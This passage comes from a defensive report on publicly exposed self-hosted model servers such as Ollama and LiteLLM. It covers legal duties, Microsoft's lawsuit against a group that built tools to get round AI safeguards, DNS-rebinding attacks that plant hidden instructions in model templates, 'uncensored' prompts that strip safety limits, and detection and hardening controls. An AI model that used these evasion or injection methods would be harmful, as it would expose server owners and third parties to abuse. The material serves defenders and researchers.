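By the same reasoning, entering LiteLLM's example key on a stranger's gateway is probably legally riskier than sending a prompt to an open Ollama server, even though the key is public.

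The U.S. Department of Justice's charging policy, *9-48.000*, also allows prosecutors to bring a case only if the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. To show this, they can point to security measures on the system, even ones that failed, to a warning the defendant received, or to the defendant's own words and behaviour. An open Ollama server normally has no security measures and gives no warning, so a case might depend on messages like the texts and online chats that prosecutors used against Thompson.

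Under the policy, prosecutors should decline cases against good-faith security researchers. This presumably protects companies such as Wiz when they try example keys on strangers' gateways. The policy doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and section 1 of the British Act has no similar exception.

A separate fraud offence in the CFAA applies to someone who took only the use of a computer if that use was worth more than $5,000 in a year, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing service. At the 26 cents a day assumed earlier for a small server's output, a full year of use is worth about $95, though a prosecutor might argue that the model's answers have value beyond the use of the machine. A thief who runs up $100,000 a day on a stolen cloud account passes the $5,000 limit in just over an hour.

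### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has used the CFAA against people it accuses of reselling access to its AI services. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of the defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says some members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, wrote tools to get around the services' safeguards, others adapted and sold them, and customers used them to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

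The case concerns other people's keys, not open model servers. Microsoft says the group collected customers' credentials from public sources, so some customers had presumably exposed their own keys. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used the keys to bypass Microsoft's "authentication gates", a phrase that fits the Supreme Court's test. Microsoft is also suing three users who don't appear to have made any prohibited images, which suggests that it regards the unauthorised access as a wrong in itself.

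These are allegations, and no court appears to have published a judgment. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to police in the US and abroad.

The owner of an open Ollama server would have more trouble suing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims, but the Ninth Circuit notes that the Supreme Court has tied them to technological harm, such as corrupted files. Deleting a model would probably count, but slowing the machine and using a dollar of electricity a day might not.

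### The owner

Leaving a port open isn't usually an offence. In the EU, the owner's duties depend mostly on what data the server handles and what kind of organisation runs it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to protect personal data in proportion to the risk. As adopted in 2016, it requires them to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, they must also tell the people affected. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, so a hobbyist running a model server at home would normally have none of these duties.

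A stranger who only sends their own prompts to an open Ollama server sees none of the owner's data, so the owner probably has nothing to report. The owner is more likely to have something to report if the exposed system is a chat interface full of customer letters or an MCP server connected to a customer database. Other cases are less clear, because Bleeding Llama could expose staff conversations even on a bare Ollama server, and an owner who discovered the open port months later might never find out whether it had.

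The NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. They must manage the risks to their networks and report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. A hospital would have to report losing its patient records system to an intruder who came in through an AI gateway, but probably not a stranger's use of a spare model server to translate a document.

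Both laws mainly concern the owner's own data and services, and neither deals clearly with people who receive phishing emails that a stranger wrote on the owner's server.

Regulators enforce the GDPR's security rules even against companies that were victims of an attack. In 2020, the UK regulator fined British Airways £20 million after intruders took customers' personal and payment details.

insecurestack argues that EU law assumes regulators can tell who operates a server and what it does. From the outside, a student's project on a machine rented from Hetzner looks the same as a server that handles customer data for a regulated company. This makes enforcement harder but doesn't remove the duty, because the company knows, or could find out, what its own server does. Regulators will probably learn about most cases from the owner's report or from a complaint by someone whose data leaked.

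### The software maker

Voluntary information sharing has so far mostly shaped how software companies disclose vulnerabilities, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) replaces part of this voluntary practice with legal duties.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the security of their products, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the reporting website. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification, both counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Companies will need evidence for their judgment of when they became aware, according to ComplexDiscovery's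 *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform*.

Some cases from earlier in 2026 would fit this duty well. By June, attackers were using the LiteLLM flaw that let them run commands. A maker that learned of such attacks today would have a day to give its first warning. TechTarget lists the introduction of malicious code into a product as a severe incident, and the altered LiteLLM releases of March match that description. Bleeding Llama probably wouldn't have qualified, because nobody has reported an attack that used it. Strangers don't need a flaw to send prompts to an open Ollama port, so Ollama could say that there is nothing to report because the interface works as designed, much as Anyscale did about Ray.

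Most of the CRA's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Annex I requires products to have a secure default configuration and to protect against unauthorised access, for instance through authentication, where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that these requirements apply. Ollama could argue that it already complies because an ordinary installation accepts only local connections. It is less clear how a regulator would view the container example that publishes the port, or an interface with no login option. Older versions of LiteLLM, which could run without a login, would be hard to defend.

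The design rules do not apply to products already on the market by that date unless their makers substantially modify them, but the reporting duty does. According to ComplexDiscovery, the article on fines also appears to take effect only in December 2027, so for now a manufacturer must report but apparently faces no fine under the CRA for failing to.

The CRA covers software supplied as part of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who shares code doesn't become a manufacturer. Organisations such as foundations that support a project intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer, are classed as open-source software stewards. Stewards have lighter duties, including keeping a security policy and cooperating with authorities. TechTarget writes that they too must report from September 2026, but ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 11 December 2027. The EU corrected the exemptions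 from fines in July 2025, so older accounts of whether stewards can be fined may be wrong.

The companies behind Ollama and LiteLLM sell paid services alongside their free software, so regulators would probably treat them as manufacturers. vLLM belongs to a foundation, which looks more like a steward.

### Hosting and internet providers

insecurestack places the immediate accountability on the cloud providers that promote self-hosted models, and thinks they have a commercial motive for saying little about the risks. This is an opinion about who ought to act, and insecurestack doesn't cite a law that makes the providers responsible for a customer's settings.

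Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company generally isn't liable for illegal material or activity on a customer's machine unless the company knows about it and fails to act. It also has no general duty to monitor its customers. An open port isn't illegal in itself, so a hosting company that receives a warning about one may have no legal duty to act.

insecurestack's argument works best for the one-click templates that providers offer for setting up a model server, because there the provider chooses the settings. If a template opened Ollama to every address, the provider would have done more to expose the server than the customer who clicked on it.

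SentinelLABS writes that cloud companies can disable a machine or revoke its credentials, but that these options often don't exist for home connections and small rented servers. This seems too pessimistic. An outside security team has no authority over a home machine, but the internet provider has a contract with the customer and controls the connection. Many providers already block outgoing mail traffic from home connections to limit spam. They probably lack a reason to spend money on the problem of open model servers, since the harm falls on other people.

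### The developer of the model

A company that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once it releases the weights, other people can copy, compress and retrain the model, and build it into products the developer never sees. SentinelLABS argues that this spreads accountability across thousands of owners, who all depend on a few model families from a small number of labs. It calls this a "governance inversion" and wants monitoring after release, procedures for disclosing weaknesses and a way to coordinate responses to misuse.

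Withholding the weights of the next Llama or Qwen model wouldn't close any open ports, even though the study's figures show that owners depend on a few model families. Existing copies would keep working, and exposed gateways would still lead to commercial models whose weights nobody can download. Withholding could limit what outsiders gain from open servers in future, but legitimate users would lose the same improvements.

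The server software is a more useful point of control than the model. SentinelLABS and Censys looked only for Ollama, so every host they counted ran it, whatever the model. If Ollama added a warning or a login, the change could reach every owner who updates. Llama's developers can't change the settings of a server that someone else runs.

Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse some requests, but server owners can weaken that training. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of those in its study, with standard "uncensored" instructions meant to remove a model's safety limits. It could count only the instructions that were visible.

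The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy, with lighter documentation rules for most open models. It adds risk-management duties for the most powerful models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. By a common estimate, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ calculations (6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion), roughly a fourteenth of that threshold, so most models on exposed servers are probably too small to qualify. None of these duties makes developers responsible for securing servers that other people run.

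Open weights also have benefits that don't depend on leaving a server open. SentinelLABS itself writes that they allow research, innovation and flexible deployment that hosted services can't match. A purchasing department can use an open model to summarise a confidential contract without sending it to another company. The tests of self-spreading programs also used open models, because a program can't copy a model whose weights stay on a provider's machines.

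## Which controls stop which step

Owners can prevent most of the misuse described so far by keeping the model server off the public internet, often by changing one setting. They still need other controls because people forget about servers, staff work remotely, and some intruders get in with a stolen key or through a software flaw.

### Finding the servers

An inventory lists every AI system an organisation runs, who is responsible for it and which credentials it holds. It blocks nothing by itself, but an organisation can't close a port on a machine it doesn't know about. Wiz found self-hosted AI software in 90% of the cloud environments it studied, so most organisations have something to list. Keeping the inventory current takes continuing staff time, because it goes out of date whenever a developer rents a new server. Cloud bills can reveal machines that nobody reported.

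The next step is to check the server from outside. Cornelißen suggests requesting the model list from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection with any VPN turned off. If a list comes back, even an empty one, the server is open. Getting no reply is weaker evidence that it is closed, because the server may still be reachable on another port, on an IPv6 address, or through a proxy or tunnel.

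The check takes minutes, so an organisation can run it every day. Even that may be too slow, because Lenhard's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours. A daily check has only about a one-in-five chance (5 ÷ 24) of finding a newly opened server in that time, but it would still prevent the months of exposure that make a server useful to outsiders.

### Private addresses and logins

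If only programs on the same machine use the model, the server should listen on 127.0.0.1. If colleagues need it, it can listen on a private network address. Either setting stops strangers from finding the server by scanning the internet. The main drawback is that staff working elsewhere need a VPN, an encrypted connection into the company's network.

A private address doesn't stop an intruder who is already on the network, or a hostile web page open in an employee's browser. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes how such a page could use DNS rebinding. The page's domain name points first to the attacker's server and then to the model server's private address, so the browser treats both as one website and lets the page send requests. Ollama normally checks which site a request came from, but DNS rebinding defeats the check if Ollama listens on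 anything other than localhost. The page could then rewrite a model's template to add hidden instructions to every later conversation, and these would remain after the route was closed.

A login stops strangers who can reach the server from using it. Ollama doesn't have one, so the owner has to add it with a proxy. To secure a single machine, Bertram (2026), in *Run Ollama on Windows Server Without Exposing Your LLMs*, sets up a background service, a fixed listening address, a proxy and encryption. An experienced administrator could probably do this in an afternoon, but a researcher who just wants to try a model may never get round to it.

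A login can also have gaps. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, found that vLLM 0.33.0 leaves two paths open, one that accepts chat requests and one that shows usage statistics. Chaudary closed both with a proxy that forwards only requests to paths the owner has listed. This is safer than blocking known bad paths, because a new version of the software may add more. Owners should test the login by sending one request without a key and another with the example key from the setup guide.

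### Separate keys and a record of who ordered the work

If 50 employees share one key, the owner can't tell whose copy leaked, and cancelling it cuts everyone off. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own gateway key with a spending limit. Separate keys for each user and service are better, though someone has to issue them and cancel them when people leave. A stolen key works until it is cancelled. Ollama, for example, says keys for its cloud service never expire.

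Kaspersky recommends short-lived tokens issued through OAuth2 or OpenID Connect, the systems behind many "sign in with" buttons. An employee signs in with a company account and receives a token that might work for an hour. A thief who copies the token can use it only until it expires, and the log shows which account it was issued to.

When an employee uses an agent, the log should identify both the employee and the agent. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard published in 2020, has separate fields for the two. Suppose an employee in purchasing asks an agent to look up a supplier. The agent exchanges the employee's token for one that identifies them both, and the gateway passes this token to the MCP server. If the server checks and logs the token, the owner has a record of who requested the lookup.

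That record is incomplete if the gateway discards the token, or if the MCP server doesn't log it and uses a shared password for the database. The record also doesn't show whether the employee wanted a particular action or the agent followed instructions hidden in an email. An outsider using an open port has no token, so identity standards can't identify that person. These standards can help the owner account for legitimate requests, which makes the remaining ones easier to notice.

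### Limiting the damage

Most servers can connect to any address on the internet, but an owner can block all outgoing connections except those to the model providers and download sites the server needs. This makes it harder for an intruder to download mining software or send out stolen keys. It would also stop many changes that strangers make to open Ollama servers. Of the 7,675 servers in Rapid7's scan, 1,817 had models downloaded from a bare IP address, and 1,721 had models from free tunnels or throwaway download sites. These groups may overlap.

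Blocking outgoing connections doesn't stop an outsider from using the model, because the reply travels back over the connection the outsider opened. Data can also leak through domain-name lookups, which many firewalls allow, so Microsoft advises filtering and logging those too. The list of allowed addresses needs upkeep, and a new tool won't work until someone adds its address.

Narrow permissions limit where an intruder can go next. A gateway can run under its own account, with access only to the database tables and cloud services it needs. Working out what the gateway needs takes time, and an intruder can still use whatever access remains. Microsoft also recommends keeping provider keys in a separate secret store instead of environment variables. This stops an intruder from simply reading the keys from those variables, but a gateway has to load a key to use it, and attackers on Wiz's decoys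 read a master key from the running program's memory.

Spending limits can reduce a loss of $100,000 a day to $50, but they don't prevent theft. The owner should set them with the provider as well as on the gateway, since a stolen provider key bypasses the gateway. Limits that are too low interrupt legitimate work. A bare model server has no bill to cap, so the owner can only limit requests or tokens at a proxy.

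Updates close known flaws, but many owners are behind on them. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys could read the version on 89% of exposed n8n servers, and that 76% of those, about 77,000 servers, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Wiz warns that attackers often start using a flaw as soon as the fix appears in public code, before the flaw has a CVE number. Quick updates take time to test and occasionally cause outages.

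Sometimes there is no update to install. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that can disable a server. There was still no fix when the organisation published the report, more than 13 months after telling Ollama about the flaw, and the only protection it could suggest was restricting access.

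| Control | Step it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | None directly, but the other controls depend on it | Machines nobody reported | Repeated staff time |
| Check from outside | Long, unnoticed exposure | Unchecked ports and tunnels, and the time between checks | A few minutes each time |
| Private listening address | Finding and using the server from the internet | Intruders on the network and hostile web pages | A VPN for remote staff |
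| Login | Use by strangers who can reach the server | Stolen keys, unprotected paths and flaws in the login | Setting up and maintaining a proxy |
| Separate, short-lived keys | Long use of a stolen key | Use until the key expires or the owner cancels it | Issuing and cancelling keys |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Downloading miners and sending out stolen data | Model replies and some hidden channels | Maintaining the allowed list |
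| Narrow permissions | Moving from the server to other systems | Anything the service needs for its own work | Finding out what it needs |
| Spending and rate limits | Very large losses | Slow use that stays below the limit | Interrupted work |
| Quick updates | Break-ins through known flaws | Flaws with no fix, and servers with no login | Testing and outages |
| Request logs and alerts | None directly, but they can shorten misuse | Anything nobody reads | False alarms, storage and staff privacy |

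An owner with time for only two of these controls should choose a private address and a regular check from outside the network. The check would catch mistakes such as a Docker command that opens a port the firewall appears to block.

### What to watch for

Zenity Labs suggests looking for very large requests, long lists of tools, placeholder keys and requests for models the server doesn't have. Placeholder keys and requests for missing models seem the most useful signs, because staff with working software should rarely send either. Ordinary coding agents also send large requests and long tool lists, so an alert for them could go off all day in a software company. Alerts can also match the wording of known attack tools, but an outsider can easily change it.

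The earliest sign is usually a request for information about the server. About three quarters of the requests to Lenhard's decoys did only this, for example by reading the model list or checking the version. Each decoy received about 1,100 requests a day on average (426,832 ÷ 14 ÷ 28), so an owner who set an alert for every outside request would soon ignore the alerts. A single alert that the server has answered an outside address is enough reason to close the port.

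The owner can detect misuse without reading prompts by monitoring load, such as tokens per hour or how busy the graphics processor is at night. But the owner can't tell from these figures whether the user is an outsider or an employee working late, and an outsider can stay below an alert threshold, as the ShadowRay miners did.

Watching which programs start on the machine is the best way to detect a break-in. A gateway that routes requests rarely needs to open a command shell or run a download tool. Wiz recommends an alert for this because it works whichever flaw the intruder used. Microsoft warns that a single such event may be an administrator's work, and gives more weight to a combination, such as a shell that reads the gateway's secrets and then contacts an unfamiliar address. The method requires security software on each machine and misses strangers who only send prompts, because they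 start no unusual programs.

### Servers nobody watches, and logs nobody should read

Clark objects that any detection based on a server's own logs requires the owner to monitor the server, but an exposed server is "by definition, one the owner is not watching". That is too strong, because an owner may watch a server closely while wrongly believing that its port is closed, but it is probably true of many exposed servers. On some of the servers Rapid7 scanned in November, the model lists still contained markers that outsiders had created in June, which anyone who looked at the lists during those five months could have seen.

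To monitor forgotten servers, a security team can scan the company's addresses from outside and collect network records for its whole cloud account, which would include machines nobody registered. Neither method would find a server that an employee rented with a personal card.

Kaspersky recommends keeping detailed logs of both requests and replies. These logs create a privacy risk that grows quickly, because each request repeats the earlier conversation. Many companies run their own models to keep source code and customer records private, but a prompt log collects that material in one place, along with anything personal that employees typed, which would make the log attractive to an intruder.

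A reasonable compromise is to keep each request's time, key, source address, model and token counts for several months, but keep the full text for only a few days and let few people read it. The log could also store a hash of each request's system prompt, which would show when an unfamiliar program had started using the server without recording the prompt itself. An owner who discovers misuse late would lose the kind of text that let Sysdig reconstruct an attack tool, but that seems acceptable for an ordinary office.

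### A night on a server for 50 staff

Suppose a company runs Ollama for 50 employees, who connect through a proxy with their own keys. Each employee sends 20 requests a day between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., averaging 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens per request, and nobody uses the server at night. A normal day therefore has 1,000 requests and 1.5 million input tokens.

One night, an outsider's agent sends 400 evenly spaced requests between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. Each includes 20 tool definitions, and the requests average 8,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. If the server reads 1,000 tokens a second and writes 30, the average request takes 18 seconds, so the server is busy for two of the four hours.

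The agent could come in through the proxy with a stolen staff key. It could also connect directly to Ollama's port, if an administrator had accidentally published it with a Docker command. The results are very different:

| Alert or limit | With a stolen key, through the proxy | Directly to the open port |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: more than 10 requests in a minute | No, the agent sends fewer than 2 | No |
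| Proxy: twice the normal requests in a day | No, the total reaches 1.4 times normal | No |
| Proxy: more than 50 tools in a request | No | No |
| Proxy: twice the normal input tokens in a day | Yes, at about 4.45 a.m. | No |
| Proxy: more than 20 requests in an hour at night | Yes, at about 1.15 a.m. | No |
| Proxy: daily limit of 100 requests per key | Yes, at about 2 a.m. at the latest, and the agent has to stop | No |
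| Host: graphics processor above 90% for 15 minutes | No, it averages about 50% | No |
| Host: more than 5 minutes of graphics work in an hour at night | Yes, at about 1.10 a.m. | Yes, at about 1.10 a.m. |
| Network: an outside connection to Ollama's own port | No | Yes, at the first connection |
| Host: an unfamiliar program starts, or the model list changes | No | No |

In the second case, the requests never pass through the proxy, so they don't trigger its alerts or appear in its log. The owner wouldn't notice them on the electricity bill either, because two hours of work would add only about 9 cents at the power use and price assumed earlier.

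An alert sent at 1.15 a.m. is of limited use if nobody opens the mailbox until 9. The daily limit on each key restricts use overnight without anyone having to respond. It is five times an employee's normal use, so it should rarely interrupt anyone, though a developer who runs agents would need a higher limit. That developer could also trigger the night-time alerts by leaving a coding agent running, but with separate keys the administrator would at least know whom to ask.

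### After finding an exposed server

If data is leaving the machine, cutting the connection comes first. Otherwise, the first task is to preserve evidence that will soon disappear. A responder can save the model list, the container's log and a list of current connections, and copy the machine's memory if they know how. Restarting the server or replacing the container can destroy some of this evidence.

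The responder can isolate the machine by blocking its incoming and outgoing traffic while leaving it running. Cornelißen treats isolating the machine and saving evidence as one step that should be finished before anyone deletes anything, and warns against starting an unfamiliar model to see what it does.

The owner should then use a clean device to cancel every credential the old machine could reach, including provider keys, database logins and any key that links it to Ollama's cloud, and to check those accounts for unfamiliar use. The replacements shouldn't go onto the old machine, because an intruder may have altered it to copy new keys, as happened in Microsoft's RAGFlow case.

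Next, the owner has to decide whether to trust the models and the host. An unexplained model may only show that a stranger used a management function, but Rapid7 advises treating the whole server as compromised. That is usually sensible, since a small Ollama server takes perhaps an hour or two to rebuild. Models stored outside the container survive a rebuild, so the owner should download the models again. The owner should also check old settings before reusing them, and compare any privately trained model with a copy or recorded fingerprint from before the exposure.

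Notification comes last in this order, but preparation should begin on the first day because legal deadlines may already be running. If personal data could be involved, the company's data protection staff need to know immediately. The owner may also need to warn employees whose conversations were on the server, and other organisations if someone used the machine to attack them.

### Do warnings to owners work?

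Researchers who find an open server can try to warn its owner, but most warnings are never read. In one campaign covering more than 44,000 vulnerable websites, only 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8%) were read. About 40% of owners who read a report fixed the problem, which would mean roughly 830 fixes, or 2.3% of the reports sent. The improvement over owners who received no warning was statistically significant but marginal.

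Letters seem to work better than emails. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports that they did in a randomised trial with 1,359 operators of German websites that were leaking information, in some cases cryptographic keys or entire databases. The problems, much like an open Ollama port, were easy to fix without breaking anything.

Rapid7 counted 1,306 open Ollama servers in Germany, few enough that mailing a warning to each owner would be affordable. Usually only the hosting companies have the owners' addresses, so they are in the best position to send the warnings.

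Experience with exposed databases suggests that some owners won't act even after a warning. *Despite warnings earlier this year* (2015) describes a gaming company that secured its database after a researcher warned it, while another company's backup database stayed open. Comparitech says some owners appear to have ignored its alerts, which covered hundreds of exposed databases.

Ransom attacks eventually made it obvious to many database owners that their servers were exposed. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) found about 56,000 open MongoDB servers and 18,000 open Elasticsearch servers, and attackers were holding 50% and 58% of them to ransom, respectively. A similar share of Ollama servers, 55%, shows signs of outside access, but their owners may never get such an obvious warning because most visitors want the model to keep working.

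### Safer defaults

Changing the software can protect people who never read a warning. It could also reach many servers, because at least 39% of the AI systems exposed in July 2026 had appeared since the previous October, according to Censys figures that Hinton reports.

Database makers eventually took this route. According to LeakIX, Redis added a protected mode in 2016 that refuses outside connections unless the owner allows them, and Elasticsearch turned on its security features by default in version 8.0. LeakIX gives no counts from before and after these changes, so its account doesn't show how much they reduced exposure. For LiteLLM, a rough estimate is possible. About 65% of the gateways that accepted the example key in February had no master key, so the later change to how LiteLLM handles a missing master key could have protected them, but not the rest, which still used the example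 key.

Ollama's maintainers haven't changed their position since the founder turned down a password check in 2024. In January 2025 another member of the project closed a request for API keys, saying external projects add such features. LeakIX reports that further code submissions in February 2025 stalled or were rejected. Ollama's documentation from November 2026 still says the local interface "does not require authentication", and the keys it describes are for the company's own cloud.

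In December 2025, GCVE's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025) recorded the missing login as a critical flaw in Ollama versions up to 0.12.3. Newer versions don't require a login for the local interface either, so a scanning tool that checks only the version might report an open server as safe.

The maintainers are right that companies use many different login systems, and a poor login can give false confidence, as vLLM's partial key check shows. But other model servers do include a login. LocalAI has accounts and keys for each user, and leaves only a few functions open to everyone, such as health checks, the login page and a description of its interface.

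Ollama could also copy Redis and refuse requests from other machines until the owner sets a key or turns the protection off. A proxy on the same machine would keep working, because its requests come from localhost. The rule would be harder to apply in a container, where ordinary requests also come from outside the container. For containers, Ollama could change its Docker example to publish the port only on 127.0.0.1, which would add a few characters to the documentation.
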